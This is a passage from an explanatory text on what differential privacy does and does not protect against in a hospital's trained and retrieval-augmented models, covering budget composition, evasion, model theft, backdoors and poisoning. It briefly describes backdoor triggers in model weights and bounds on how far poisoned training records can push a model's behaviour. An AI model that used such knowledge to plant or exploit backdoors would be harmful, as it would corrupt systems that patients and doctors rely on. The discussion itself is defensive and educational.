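Language models raise the problem more often because people type so much into them. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded documents, retrieved text and conversation logs as places where personal information can leak even if nobody trains a model on them. It also notes that language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. A model could guess a user's age or home town from a few messages without memorising anything about that user, so DP training wouldn't prevent this.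 If the hospital later trains a new model on its logs, the people in them become data subjects and need their own guarantee.

Many systems also use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Suppose the hospital connects a DP-trained model to its patient files so that doctors can ask about past cases. The model can copy a sentence from Maria's file into an answer, whatever ε was used in training.

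The hospital can apply DP to the answers instead. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that works roughly as follows:

1. The system retrieves the documents most relevant to the question.
2. It pairs each document with the question separately, so that each document influences only one draft answer.
3. It finds the words that are most common across the drafts, using noise to hide the effect of any one document.
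4. The model answers the question again with only those words as help.

A detail found only in Maria's file is unlikely to appear in enough drafts to be kept in the third step. That protects her, but it makes the method poorly suited to a doctor who needs to know about Maria in particular.

Each answer also uses up privacy budget. If each answer uses ε = 0.1 for the patients in the collection, 50 answers use up to ε = 5 by simple addition. Sampling documents at random would reduce the privacy loss per answer, as sampling scans does in DP-SGD, but a search always picks the closest matches. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) warns that without random sampling, the privacy loss can grow quickly after only a few uses. *Private-RAG* (2025) proposes two methods designed to answer many questions under one guarantee.

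### Retrained models and other curators

The hospital may retrain its model every year as new patients arrive. Maria's scan stays in the data, so each new version reveals a little more about her. An attacker with several versions can compare them, or combine them so that some of the noise averages out. DP still limits what the attacker can learn about her, but the limit depends on the total ε for all the versions.

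Suppose each year's model satisfies 0.1-zCDP, as in the private-selection example, which gives ε = 2.45 at δ = 10^-6. The hospital can add the ε values, or add the ρ values and convert the total to ε.

| Years that include Maria's scan | Total ε, adding the ε values | Total ε, adding the ρ values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 5.76 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 8.43 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 12.5 |

Simple addition also sums the δ values, while the last column keeps δ at 10^-6. Even by the better method, Maria's guarantee weakens from moderate to very little over ten years. For a patient who joined in the last year, only that year's privacy loss of 2.45 counts.

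To keep the ten-year total at ε = 2.45, the hospital could limit each yearly model from the start to a tenth of the budget, or ρ = 0.01. Each model would then have an ε of about 0.75 and need roughly 3.2 times as much noise. The hospital could also retrain less often, or drop each scan from the data after a few years.

If a second hospital also trains a model on Maria's records, with its own 0.1-zCDP guarantee, her total ε rises from 2.45 to 3.52. This happens even if neither hospital knows about the other, and normally nobody tracks her total. Dwork notes that a person's privacy loss accumulates over a lifetime and across every database that includes them, and therefore treats the choice of ε as a social question.

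A curator can try to use contracts to stop recipients from combining releases. Kifer and colleagues describe giving each research group its own privacy budget, on condition that the groups don't share what they learn. Each group's ε then applies to that group alone, but if two groups break the agreement and pool their results, their budgets add up. This approach doesn't work for weights on a public website, where anyone can download every version.

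### Attacks on what the model does

In an *evasion* attack, an attacker alters a scan so that the model misreads it, with a change too small for a doctor to notice. The attack exploits the finished model's mistakes and needs no information about any training record, so DP doesn't address it.

Defending against evasion can weaken privacy. A common defence trains the model to give the same answer for small variations of each training image. Strobel and Shokri explain that this gives individual images more influence on the model, and report experiments in which it made membership inference easier. If the hospital used this defence within DP-SGD, clipping and adding noise as usual, its stated ε would still hold.

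*Model theft* means copying a model that its owner wanted to keep private, typically by querying it many times and training an imitation on the outputs. This isn't a concern for the hospital, which gives its weights away, but it can harm a company that sells access to a model, and DP doesn't prevent it. The patients' privacy guarantee still covers the copy, because training on the model's outputs is post-processing.

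A *backdoor* makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this from memorising data or inferring facts about people, because the model has learned to link the trigger to a chosen response. DP offers no protection if the backdoor was already in the pretrained weights the hospital started from.

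The guarantee also does not restrict how people use a working model. An employer could use the hospital's network to reject job applicants who show signs of disease. Ponomareva and colleagues caution that DP deals only with anonymising data, not with other privacy principles such as consent and transparency about how organisations use data.

### A limited defence against poisoned data

DP does help against poisoning attacks that add only a few bad records to the training data to change a model's behaviour. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, explain that DP training keeps any single data point from having a disproportionate effect on the model. Strobel and Shokri see grounds for "cautious optimism" because privacy and resistance to poisoning both require that a model change little when its training data change. But poisoning usually involves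 many records, and the DP guarantee is defined for the worst-case change to one.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to call a particular marked scan healthy, and a model trained on clean data would do so with probability p. Under group privacy, adding k poisoned records can raise this probability to at most

e^(kε) · p + k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ.

The table applies this to the hospital's two training lengths, with p = 0.1% and δ = 10^-6.

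| Poisoned records among a million | Highest chance after one pass (ε = 0.59) | Highest chance after 100 passes (ε = 4.62) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 1.9% | No limit |
| 10 | 37% | No limit |
| 12 | No limit | No limit |

After 100 passes, two poisoned records are enough to make the theorem useless. Even at ε = 0.59, it gives no useful protection against an attacker who can add a dozen scans to a dataset of a million. A dozen clipped gradients would probably do much less harm than the formula allows, but stopping an attacker who can submit thousands of scans requires other defenses, such as checking where the scans came from.

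### Which attacks the guarantee covers

In this table, "yes" means that DP limits the attack to the extent that ε and δ allow, which may be very little at ε = 8. Every "yes" assumes that the curator ran the algorithm correctly and counted every use of the data that affected the release.

| Attack | Covered? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference from the released model | Yes | The unit of privacy includes everything the person contributed |
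| Guessing an attribute or reconstructing a record | Yes | How easy the secret was to guess beforehand |
| Extraction of training text | Yes | The text appears in few protected units |
| Linking the release with outside information | Yes | No further assumption |
| Poisoning meant to expose a record | Yes | No further assumption |
| Crafted starting weights meant to expose a record | Yes | The curator uses the standard ε, without a discount for hidden steps |
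| Reading noised checkpoints | Yes | The make-up of each batch stays secret |
| Comparing several releases | Yes, at the total ε | Every release that uses the person's data has DP |
| Inference from the chosen settings or from curated public data | Only if the choice was private | The curator adds the ε of the choice to the total |
| Attacks on filters and published accuracy figures | Only if these are private too | The curator adds their ε to the total |
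| Attacks on rounding, running time or faulty sampling | No | The software matches the proof |
| Theft by hackers or insiders, and court orders | No | Security, the law, and how much data the curator keeps |
| A curator who lies about ε or misuses the data | No | Honesty, or outside verification |
| Secrets that appear in many people's records | Less with each record | The number of records that contain the secret |
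| Extraction of public pretraining data | No | The care taken in choosing those data, or pretraining with DP |
| Inference from patterns in the population | No | Rules on how people may use the model |
| Property inference | No | The curator knows which property to hide |
| Leaks of prompts, uploads and retrieved documents | No | Security, or a separate DP method for the answers |
| Poisoning or backdoors that use a few training records | Partly | A small ε and very few poisoned records |
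| Backdoors already in the starting weights | No | A trustworthy supplier |
| Evasion, model theft and harmful use | No | Defences unrelated to DP |
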